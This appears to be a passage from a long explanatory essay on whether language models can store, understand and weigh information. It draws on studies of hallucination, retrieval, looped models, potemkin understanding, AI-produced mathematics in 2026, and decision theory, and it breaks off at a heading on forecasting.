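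Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how training to decline works inside Claude. A circuit that leads to "I don't know" is on by default, and features for familiar names switch it off. Claude therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declines one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, Claude answered that Batkin played chess. Claude can also invent an answer without such intervention if it recognizes a name but has stored nothing else about the person.

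Training can make this signal much better without adding any knowledge. In 2025, OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 per cent | 75 per cent | 1 per cent |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 per cent | 26 per cent | 52 per cent |

The newer model answered slightly fewer questions correctly but made about a third as many errors. Even so, more than half the answers it did give were wrong. SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard for models, so error rates on everyday questions should be far lower. Both models were also small and had no web search. Still, a model's confident answer about an obscure fact can be very unreliable when it comes from memory alone.

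### Looking facts up

The simplest alternative to relying on a model's parameters for facts is to put a document in its context window. Since 2024, some models have had context windows that hold a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. The document's facts are available word for word, but the model still has to find the right one.

Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Accuracy can also suffer, because an attention head has to divide its attention among all those tokens. Suppose the token it needs has a match score of 10, and n others have a score of 0. The standard formula gives the right token this share:

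share = e^10 ÷ (e^10 + n)

The matching token's share of attention is 96 per cent with 1,000 other tokens, 18 per cent with 100,000 and 2 per cent with a million. Real networks have many attention heads and can learn to give good matches higher scores, so their performance doesn't decline in such a regular way. But the competition between tokens resembles the fan effect, in that a fixed amount of attention is spread over more items.

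Ali Modarressi and colleagues measured the effect in 2025 with a test called NoLiMa. They hid one sentence in a long text, for example that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and asked which character had been to Dresden. The question and the sentence share no key words, so the model has to recall that the opera house is in Dresden to connect them. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3 per cent on short texts to 69.7 per cent on texts of 32,000 tokens. Newer models may well do better, but a model that accepts a million tokens can't necessarily use them all.

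For larger collections, a program can pick out a few passages and put only those in the context window. It uses a network to turn every passage into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. It then turns the question into a vector and looks for the passages whose vectors are nearest. With 10 million passages and 1,000 numbers per vector, comparing the question with every passage takes 10 billion multiplications.

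Most systems take a shortcut rather than compare the question with every passage. One method sorts the passages into groups in advance. With 10 million passages in 3,000 groups, each group holds about 3,300. The program compares the question with the centre of each group, then searches only the nearest group, which takes about 6,300 comparisons instead of 10 million. If the number of groups grows with the square root of the collection's size, so does the work, and searching a hundred times as many passages takes only about ten times as much. The method can miss the best passage if it lies just inside a neighbouring group. Searching several groups makes this less likely but takes longer.

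The nearest passage may also be the wrong one, since a question about the dose of one blood thinner is very close in meaning to a passage about the dose of another. Web search adds newer facts and gives people a source to check, but the model has to choose good search terms and recognize unreliable pages. If the search finds nothing, the model must again guess or decline to answer. The analysis in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also covers models that search.

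### A lookup table inside the network

The Chinese company DeepSeek has developed Engram, a memory that lies between parameters and a database. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), which introduced Engram, starts from the observation that transformers have no direct way to look anything up. A model needs several layers to recognize a name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the paper's example, the model has recognized only Wales, the country, by the third layer.

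Engram uses a fixed formula, called a hash function, to turn the last few tokens into row numbers in a large table of trained vectors. It fetches those rows and adds them to the token's vector. The same phrase always leads to the same rows, even where it means something different. A gate therefore compares the fetched vectors with the context and reduces their effect when they don't fit (*Let the Gate Decide*, 2026).

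A released model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), now uses this design, with 196 billion parameters in its lookup tables. It looks up the last two, three and four tokens at two places in the network, using eight hash functions for each length. For each token, it therefore reads 48 rows of 256 numbers, or about one in 16 million of the stored numbers. Because the row numbers depend only on the text, the computer can start fetching the rows from ordinary memory before the network needs them. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) describes this lookup method as needing a lot of storage but little computation.

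Engram shows that a network can gain much more memory with little extra computation per token. Its effect on reliability is probably more limited, because it looks up phrases of up to four tokens rather than answers to questions. It can help the model recognize a princess or a drug by name, but the other layers still have to work out which fact about them answers the question.

### A person with a search engine

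The doctor in the hospital example didn't know the dose, looked it up and then knew it as well as any model. When someone needs a single fact and knows they need it, a search engine removes most of the model's advantage in knowledge. The person is slower, but also has a source in front of them.

The advantage returns when nobody knows what to look for. If a patient takes 20 drugs, there are 190 possible pairs, and a doctor is unlikely to search for every one. A model that has read about a rare interaction may mention it without being asked. It may also miss the interaction or invent one, so it is most useful here for suggesting what to look up.

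The first half of the second premise is true. A large model usually produces a token within a few hundredths of a second, while Anderson's participants took over a second, though their time included reading the sentence and pressing a button. The second half is true of facts that the training text states often and in many ways, but not of rare facts recalled from parameters alone. The model may fail to produce those, or may invent something in the same fluent tone. External memory makes recall of rare facts much more reliable, but the model then has to search and read before it answers, which reduces its speed advantage.

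## Storing information and understanding it

A medical student can memorize the doses of fifty drugs and still not know what to do when a patient's kidneys fail and one of the drugs builds up in the blood. The student has stored the facts and can retrieve them, but doesn't understand them well enough to use them. Similarly, even perfect recall would not establish the third premise, that networks can understand and weigh what they retrieve.

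Understanding something here means being able to explain it, combine it with other information and apply it to new cases. Because this definition concerns what someone can do rather than what understanding feels like, researchers can test whether a machine understands something without first settling whether the machine is conscious.

### What philosophers mean by understanding

Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), argues that a person can know many facts one at a time, but understands a subject only by grasping how the facts fit together. His example is someone who learns from a history book why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. If the book is right only by luck, many philosophers would deny that the reader knows these things, because the book could easily have been wrong. Kvanvig thinks the reader still understands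 them, because he or she can correctly answer questions about what led to what.

In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a blood thinner is dangerous after brain surgery can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and work out the danger from the reasons for it. They can also do this for a similar case, such as a patient with a bleeding ulcer. A person who has only heard from a doctor that the drug is dangerous, and why, may know both things without having these abilities.

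Kvanvig and Hills hold that understanding requires truth, though Kvanvig allows mistakes about minor details. Catherine Elgin disagrees. She points out that physicists understand gases with the help of a law that treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, and no real gas is like that. She thinks a useful falsehood can be part of understanding, and a theory that is wrong in important ways can still improve on the one before it.

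If Elgin is right, a language model that gets some facts wrong might still understand a subject. Even on the stricter views, a few wrong dates would not matter much. The harder disagreement is over what "grasping" involves. The definition above is closest to that of Hills, who describes abilities a machine could show in a test. Its drawback is that a machine may meet it when some philosophers would say that nothing in the machine grasps anything.

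### A machine that answers from a table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour, all written in advance by its programmers. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence came from the programmers.

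Nobody could build it. A language model typically chooses from about 100,000 different tokens, so the number of possible 50-token messages is

100,000^50 = (10^5)^50 = 10^250

A table with a reply to each would need 10^250 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

Most of those messages would be gibberish, which Block's programmers could leave out. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that even a perfect predictor would have about 2.6 bits of uncertainty per token. At that rate, there are roughly 2^130, or 10^39, plausible messages of 50 tokens. The hypothetical network with 1.6 trillion parameters could hold at most about 6 × 10^12 bits, so a table with one bit per message would be more than 10^26 times too large for it.

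A model that replies sensibly to almost any message must therefore work out most of its replies from something far smaller than a table. This doesn't prove that the model understands them, because a collection of crude rules would also be far smaller.

Block's machine fails the definition of understanding because no case is new to it. A tester who didn't know what was in the table could not discover this, however many questions they asked. The same problem affects tests of language models. A correct answer is good evidence of understanding only if the tester has reason to think the model had not already stored it.

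### The Chinese room

John Searle's objection, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), would apply even to a machine that works out every answer. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He follows the rules for matching and copying symbols and sends back answers that seem to come from a native speaker. Searle does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he understands no Chinese, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

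The most common answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room. The understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes, just as no single nerve cell understands Chinese. Searle responded that he could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, and that he would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Defenders of the robot reply accept that the room lacks something and propose connecting the program to cameras and limbs, so that its symbol for "rice" has some link to rice. Von der Malsburg similarly demands that machines be anchored in a real and social environment. Searle answered that the cameras would only send him more symbols. Other critics asked how anyone knows that another person understands Chinese, if not from what that person says and does. Searle thought this confused how people detect understanding with what understanding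 is.

Daniel Dennett objected that the story leads people to imagine something much too simple, and the arithmetic supports him. A network with a trillion parameters does about two trillion additions and multiplications for each token. A man doing one operation a second without sleeping would need more than 60,000 years to produce a single token. People's intuitions about a man with a rulebook may be a poor guide to a process on that scale.

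Searle's argument still challenges the view that good answers prove a conscious grasp of meaning. It matters less to the third premise. If the room could explain a treatment, combine it with the patient's history and apply it to a case nobody had written rules for, its advice would be just as useful whether or not Searle was right.

### The man who remembered almost everything

Alexander Luria, a Soviet psychologist, studied Solomon Shereshevsky for almost thirty years and described him in *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968). Shereshevsky could repeat lists of 70 words or numbers and could recall some of them more than fifteen years later. Synaesthesia, a condition in which one sense sets off another, helped him turn each item into a vivid mental picture.

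Shereshevsky's memory didn't make him good at abstraction. Luria once gave him a table of numbers whose rows ran 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6. Shereshevsky memorized it picture by picture, as usual, without noticing the pattern. Metaphors confused him because each word brought up its own image, and he struggled with words such as "nothing" that have no natural picture.

This man's case shows that a person can recall far more than other people without understanding it better. Someone with an ordinary memory would have had a good reason to look for the pattern in the table, since they would then have far fewer numbers to remember. But one case can't show that a large memory harms understanding. Synaesthesia may have caused both his strengths and his difficulties, and Luria also describes practical puzzles that the man solved easily because he could picture them.

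### Compression as a reason to find patterns

The best argument for linking storage with understanding rests on that reason. There are a million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999, and each answer takes about 11 bits, so storing every answer takes about 11 million bits. Adding column by column requires only the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, which probably take less than 1,000 bits in all. A network with too little room for the million answers can get them all right only by learning something like the rule. The writer Ted Chiang made this point about arithmetic in a 2023 New Yorker essay that was otherwise sceptical of ChatGPT.

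A network trained to predict text is also learning to compress it. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) tested about thirty open models and found that those that compressed new text best also had the highest average scores on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. The correlation was very strong, at about 0.95. This does not show that compression causes the ability, because larger models with better training would be expected to do well at both.

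Experiments with the board game Othello give more direct evidence. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The lists contained only the names of squares, with no rules or picture of a board. The trained network chose illegal moves only about 0.01 per cent of the time. To rule out memorization, the team picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. When this network had to continue games with that opening, its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

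The team could also read where the discs were from the network's internal vectors. When they altered those vectors to represent a different board position, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position. The network had therefore developed a working model of the board by learning to predict moves.

Prediction doesn't always produce such a good model. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes through Manhattan. It gave valid directions almost every time, but its answers implied a map with streets that don't exist. When the team closed 1 per cent of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100 to 67 per cent. The pressure to compress pushes a network towards structure, but the network may learn only enough to predict the usual routes.

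The argument also has little to offer for facts that follow no rule, such as birthdays.

### Repeating layers

If storage and understanding were the same thing, improving one would improve the other. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), using networks that send each token through the same stack of layers several times. The repetition adds computation but no parameters.

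They measured storage with invented biographies, as Allen-Zhu and Li had done. They trained networks of 1 to 40 million parameters on up to 500,000 biographies, repeating each one 1,000 times. The networks stored about 2 bits per parameter with either one pass or four.

The team then tested how well networks could use a small amount of knowledge. The task was arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 23, so 5 × 7 + 4 gives 39, which becomes 16. The networks had to answer without writing out any steps. The table shows their accuracy on the longest expressions in the hardest version of the task, where guessing would score about 4 per cent.

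| Layers with their own parameters | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7.5 per cent |
| 2 | 6 | 78.0 per cent |
| 3 | 1 | 11.0 per cent |
| 3 | 4 | 92.2 per cent |
| 6 | 1 | 20.0 per cent |
| 6 | 2 | 35.1 per cent |
| 12 | 1 | 34.8 per cent |

Every looped network in the table does the same amount of computation as the ordinary 12-layer one. The network with three layers and four passes scored far higher than the 12-layer network, although it had a quarter as many layers to store information in. All the networks had the same training budget, so the 12-layer network might have matched it with more training. The team suspects that a looped network learns a rule once and reuses it, while an ordinary network has to learn it again in each layer that needs it.

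Looping should also help with questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" If a network identifies Texas only after the layers that could supply the capital, it can use those layers on the next pass. In the team's experiments, looped networks needed fewer examples to learn three-step questions about who taught whom. Their full-sized models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, roughly matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most tests, although other developers had trained the ordinary models on different data.

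Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion separately in *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size*. They call the extra depth from repeated layers "virtual logical depth". They trained networks on a sequence of 640,000 random numbers, which carries about 10 million bits, and found that repeating layers hardly changed how much information the networks stored. This is weaker evidence than the biographies because their formula measures how certain a network is about the next number without checking whether its prediction is correct.

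The reasoning test used word problems that take 15 steps to solve. A four-layer network with 50 million parameters solved 46.3 per cent of them, and the same design with its layers repeated to a depth of 12 solved 62.05 per cent. An ordinary 12-layer network with 150 million parameters solved 61.15 per cent. The test had only 500 problems, so the last two scores are effectively equal. Repetition did not always help, and in one case a depth of 32 did worse than a depth of 16.

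Both teams worked mostly with small networks and artificial tasks, but they found that networks could get much better at using information without storing more of it. This fits the history of larger models, which have improved quickly at reasoning while recall at a given size has hardly changed.

### Facts a model can state but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li studied the opposite case, in which a network recalls facts perfectly but fails to use them. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, they trained a network on invented people until it could give every person's birth month correctly. They then trained it on 25,000 questions and answers about whether a person was born in an even month, and tested it on people who had not appeared in those questions. The network still failed, although it only had to learn which of the 12 months were even.

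The network could answer when it first wrote down the month. Including such written steps in training did not help it answer without them. Comparing two people was just as hard. With 100 possible values to rank, accuracy was barely better than guessing after 2.5 million examples.

GPT-4 had the same difficulty with real people. It gave the right birthday for 99 per cent of 4,779 celebrities, but correctly judged whether they were born in an even month only 50.7 per cent of the time. Asked which of two celebrities was born first, it was right 81.6 per cent of the time overall, but only 52.3 per cent when both were born between 1900 and 1910. Knowing roughly when someone was born may be enough for most pairs, but it doesn't help with people born a few years apart.

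GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two numbers in a question was even without writing out the sum, so the problem wasn't the idea of evenness. It failed when it had to apply that idea to a fact from its own parameters.

Allen-Zhu and Li describe this as a difference between models and people, who can do such tasks in their heads. But a person asked whether a friend was born in an even month probably thinks "October" first and then "ten", which is much like writing the step down. Reasoning models now write such steps routinely, so the failure should matter much less than it did for GPT-4, though every extra token takes time. The looped networks learned to combine several facts or calculations without writing anything, which casts some doubt on Allen-Zhu and Li's suggestion that the weakness may be inherent to generative language models.

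### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Exams for people rely on people misunderstanding things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will reveal the mistake. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call a set of questions a keystone if a person who answers them all correctly must understand the concept. None of the usual human misunderstandings would produce those answers.

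A language model might misunderstand a concept in a way no person would, so it could pass the keystone questions and still get the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that a Russian minister is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes a verse that doesn't fit it, and then recognizes that the words don't rhyme.

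They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2 per cent of the time. For concepts that a model had defined correctly, they then asked it to use the concept in three ways:

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28 per cent |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40 per cent |
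| Edit something to make it an example, or stop it being one | 0.40 | 40 per cent |

The two columns differ in the first row because guessing there would be right half the time. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that error rate so that 1 would mean no better than chance. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look worse, and it halves all three figures. But Mancoridis and colleagues describe the doubling only for tasks with a 50 per cent chance of success and apply it to the classification scores, so the two 40 per cent figures should not be halved.

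The post's other objections are better. Students often memorize definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition is a poor keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried longer keystones, which included several correct classifications as well as the definition, but this improved the models' later answers only modestly. They did not give people the same tasks, however, so nobody can say how unusual the models' failures are.

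A separate test avoids some of these problems. The team asked a model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model to say which of the two it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04, so such high inconsistency doesn't seem to be a permanent feature of language models. But a consistent model can still be wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many mistakes as the other models on the three tasks in the table.

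A model may fail a test of an ability it has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, its use on one occasion. A child may fail a test because the question confused her. A model reads tokens rather than sounds, so a bad rhyme may have more to do with its access to sounds than with its understanding of rhyme. However, an ability that often fails to appear is of limited use to someone relying on the model's advice.

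More recent tests still find a gap between having knowledge and applying it. *KLEAR* (2026) compares questions in Korean that require the same knowledge but progressively more work to apply it. For three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge rose from 37.3 per cent of errors at the easiest level to 76.9 per cent at the hardest. Supplying the necessary knowledge fixed most errors at the middle level. At the hardest level, the eight models scored between 62.7 and 94.3 per cent even when given the knowledge, so the gap was large for some models and fairly small for the best.

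Broad knowledge can make an omission harder to notice. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot definitions that researchers had altered. One altered definition described a standby component that takes over after a failure, but omitted the requirement that the failure be in the primary component. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. The researchers chose these cases because they showed this pattern, so the count does not mean that reasoning models did worse overall. Their explanation is that a model with broad knowledge fills in the missing words and so misses the omission. A doctor who unconsciously fills in the gaps in an incomplete note makes the same kind of mistake.

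### New mathematics in 2026

Unsolved mathematics problems avoid the difficulty raised by Block's machine, because a model can't have stored an answer that nobody has found. FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems commissioned by Epoch AI, comes close to meeting this condition, since mathematicians wrote the problems for it and most are unpublished. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems.

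That is a remarkable change, though OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems. The test also marks only the final answer, which a model can sometimes reach without a complete argument. Proofs of unsolved problems are better evidence, if the problems really are unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts, the model had found existing papers that the list's editor didn't know about, which was useful but not the discovery people had taken it for.

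Checking a new proof is slow work for experts. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can do part of it. Someone translates the proof into Lean, and the computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. Lean can't check whether the translated statement is the one mathematicians cared about, so people still have to compare the two.

In August 2026, OpenAI published Astra's solutions to ten old problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding all ten would cost about $2,000 at its prices for a commercial model. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean versions of the solutions left no steps unproved. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Combining existing ideas into a new proof is still a form of understanding, and much human mathematics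 works the same way, but relying on those ideas makes the results less original than OpenAI had suggested.

A month later, OpenAI published an unreleased model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the solution took about 88 hours, and translation and checking took 17 more. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, so the mismatch is probably not fatal. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accuse OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which it denies.

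On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. More than half of them therefore depended on human checking that had barely begun.

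Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three less than 24 hours after releasing them. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said its own audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones.

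Later claims show why a Lean proof doesn't settle everything. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and said this was part of a problem with a million-dollar prize. A critic's blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, replies that the official description of the problem specifically excludes the weak kind of existence that the model proved. A proof checker can't resolve this dispute because it is about what the theorem means.

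The best-checked recent example may be Valiant's conjecture of 1979, which says that some formulas are easy to define but impossible to calculate efficiently. OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs on 23 November, each with a version in Lean. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof also passed checks by three independently written programs, although there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians.

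The checked results are strong evidence that models can combine and apply what they know in new cases, even if a good share of the unchecked manuscripts turn out to be wrong. Recall can't explain these results. Blind trial and error can't either, because there are about 10^39 plausible texts of only 50 tokens, and most proofs are much longer.

The evidence that models can explain their results is weaker. A mathematician writing in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague couldn't make sense of the paper and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. By Hills's standard, a solver who can't explain a result clearly understands it less than one who can, though the paper's lack of clarity may partly reflect poor writing rather than poor understanding.

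The third premise's claim about understanding therefore has good support in mathematics, but this doesn't establish it for medicine or law. OpenAI could discard thousands of failed attempts and use a computer to check many of the rest, whereas a hospital has no program that can confirm a treatment plan before the patient receives it. The tests of definitions and applied knowledge also suggest that a model can understand one question very well and a similar one poorly, which is harder to notice when nobody can check the answer.

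## Having information and judging what to do

A bank's computer estimates that a card payment has a 20 per cent chance of being fraudulent. To decide whether to refuse the payment, the bank also has to consider how much a fraud would cost and how much trouble a wrong refusal would cause. The third premise is that machines can weigh what they retrieve as well as understand it, and weighing means considering both the probabilities and the consequences.

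### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) divides a decision into two parts, using card fraud as an example. Prediction means using known information to produce new information, such as the chance that a payment is fraudulent. Judgement means working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. In ordinary use, judgement also includes deciding how far to trust the evidence, but the narrower meaning makes it possible to calculate what each part contributes.

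Suppose that refusing a genuine payment (a false alarm) costs 1, approving a fraudulent one (a miss) costs 9, and correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability of fraud, refusing has an expected cost of 1 − p and approving has an expected cost of 9p. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1

At 20 per cent, the bank should refuse. Now suppose the customer is stranded abroad with no other card, so that a wrong refusal costs 4 instead of 1. The general rule is

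threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which gives 4/13, or about 0.31. The bank should now approve the payment, although its information about the fraud is the same as before.

A larger memory can make the probability estimate more accurate, but this helps only if the new estimate crosses the threshold. If the bank's computer retrieves a thousand more details about the customer and raises its estimate from 20 to 28 per cent, the bank should still refuse in the first case and still approve in the second.

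Agrawal and colleagues also have a model in which prediction and judgement are worth more together. A person chooses between a safe option and a risky one, which may be good or bad in each of two possible states of the world. Prediction reveals which state the world is in, and judgement reveals whether the risky option is good in each state. The table shows an example in which the safe option is worth 2, the risky one is worth 10 or −10, all the possibilities are equally likely, and judgement takes no effort.

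| What the person has | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| Perfect prediction only | 2 |
| Perfect judgement only | 4 |
| Both | 6 |

Prediction alone adds nothing. Someone who knows the state of the world, but not whether the risky option is good in that state, still does best to play safe. Someone with judgement alone can take the risk when the risky option is good in both states, which happens a quarter of the time. Adding prediction to judgement raises the payoff from 4 to 6. In the full model, where judgement takes effort, prediction and judgement still reinforce each other as long as judgement isn't too difficult.

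The distinction helps explain why Hinton was too quick to dismiss radiologists. Agrawal and colleagues recount that he said in 2016 that it was no longer worth training them. A machine might report that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign, a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance of not being real. Someone still has to decide whether those chances justify an invasive examination, but that person need not be a radiologist, so better predictions could still change the profession a great deal.

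### Where the costs come from

Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people can judge, because an AI had no way other than simple experiments to work out what a person values. That was reasonable in 2019, but language models have since learned from an enormous amount of writing about what people want and regret. A current chatbot can guess that a stranded traveller would mind a refused payment more than someone at home with other cards.

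Such a guess is a prediction about what people value, and it can be wrong about an individual. The woman in the hospital example feared another operation more than the clot. A model could not have learned this from medical papers, even if it remembered every one, but a question to her could have revealed it. In other cases, somebody has to decide how much a harm should count, because more information would not settle it. If the bank loses money to fraud and the customer bears the trouble of a wrong refusal, somebody has to decide how much that trouble should count.

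In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made the stronger claim that computers only reckon, or calculate, and that no AI then conceived came close to judgement. The abstract of his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, published by the University of Copenhagen, defines judgement as deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, he held that judgement requires a stake in the outcome. Living creatures have a stake because their decisions can kill them, but computers have none, and Smith argued that more data or computing power would not give them one.

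One reply is that good judgement can be tested by its results. A bank can run two fraud systems on the same payments and compare the losses without asking whether either system cares. Having a stake in the outcome can also make judgement worse. In a 1973 talk to investment researchers, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people drift from their own policies, often because they are making or losing money.

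However, results are a limited test of judgment. Four out of five payments with a 20 per cent chance of fraud are genuine, so a correct policy of refusing them will look wrong most of the time. A fair test needs many decisions, and someone has to set the cost of each kind of error beforehand. Baron and Hershey (1988) point out that an observer may learn something from an outcome about the probabilities behind a decision, but nothing about what the decision maker valued.

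Smith's argument is more convincing about responsibility. A customer who loses money through a bad decision can demand an explanation and compensation from the bank, but demanding them from a program that has nothing to lose would be pointless. This is a good reason to hold a person or an institution responsible for a machine's decisions, but much weaker evidence that the decisions will be bad.

### Whether more information helps

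Slovic also described a study of eight expert handicappers, who predict the results of horse races from the horses' past performances. He gave them a list of 88 facts available about each horse and asked which 5 they would most like to have, then which 10, 20 and 40. The handicappers then ranked the top five horses in 40 past races, with the names disguised. They judged each race with 5 facts per horse, then with 10, 20 and 40, and stated their confidence each time.

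On average, they were as accurate with 5 facts as with 40. Three became less accurate as they got more information, two improved and three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident. When they judged a race again with the same information, they often changed their rankings, and more often when they had more facts.

The study had only eight people, so it can't rule out a small benefit from extra facts. The handicappers had also picked the most useful facts first, so the later ones may have added little. The rise in confidence is harder to justify. Under the threshold rule, a person who becomes surer without becoming more accurate will act in cases where they should have held back.

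Part of the trouble is that human judgment is inconsistent, a problem formulas avoid. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reviews evidence that adding up weighted facts by formula predicts better than human experts do. He argues that even randomly chosen weights can outperform experts if each fact counts in the right direction. In his study of admissions to a graduate school, past grades alone predicted students' success better than a committee that had much more information about them.

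The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that ignoring information can improve predictions even when a computer does the calculation. Their rule "take the best" predicts which of two things has more of something, such as which of two cities has more people. It checks the most reliable clue first, for instance whether only one of the cities is a capital. If that clue doesn't separate the two, it goes on to the next, and it stops at the first clue that does.

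In a study published in 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule, take the best, with multiple regression on 20 sets of data. Multiple regression is a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. On the data it had learned from, regression was slightly more accurate, with 77 per cent of answers right against 75 for take the best. On new cases, take the best was right 71 per cent of the time and regression 68 per cent, although take the best used only 2.4 clues on average and regression used 7.7.

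Regression lost because it had fitted some coincidences. Suppose we have 88 facts about the two horses in a race, none of which has anything to do with winning. Each fact favours one horse, and that horse wins half the time. Over 10 races, each fact has a 5.5 per cent chance of favouring the winner at least 8 times, so about five of the 88 will seem to predict winners. Over 1,000 races, practically none would be right 80 per cent of the time.

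Large models can gain from data that would mislead a small study because they get more examples to learn from, whereas Slovic's handicappers got more facts about each example. In 2016, Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a network to find diabetic eye disease in photographs, and its performance kept improving until it had seen about 60,000 images. Language models also predict text better when trained on more of it. Gigerenzer's results apply most strongly to decisions with few precedents, where even a model with a large memory has little to learn from.

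People can also benefit from gathering more information. In three experiments, *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* found that people who were more willing to question their own views collected more information before making an estimate, and those who collected more did better. The paper limits this finding to information that helps predict the outcome.

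Useless additions can make machines less accurate too. In spring 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for AI programs (bots), tried combining forecasts from different numbers of bots. Combinations of the best two to ten bots did about equally well. Beyond ten, accuracy began to fall because the added bots were weaker.

### Forecasting against skilled people

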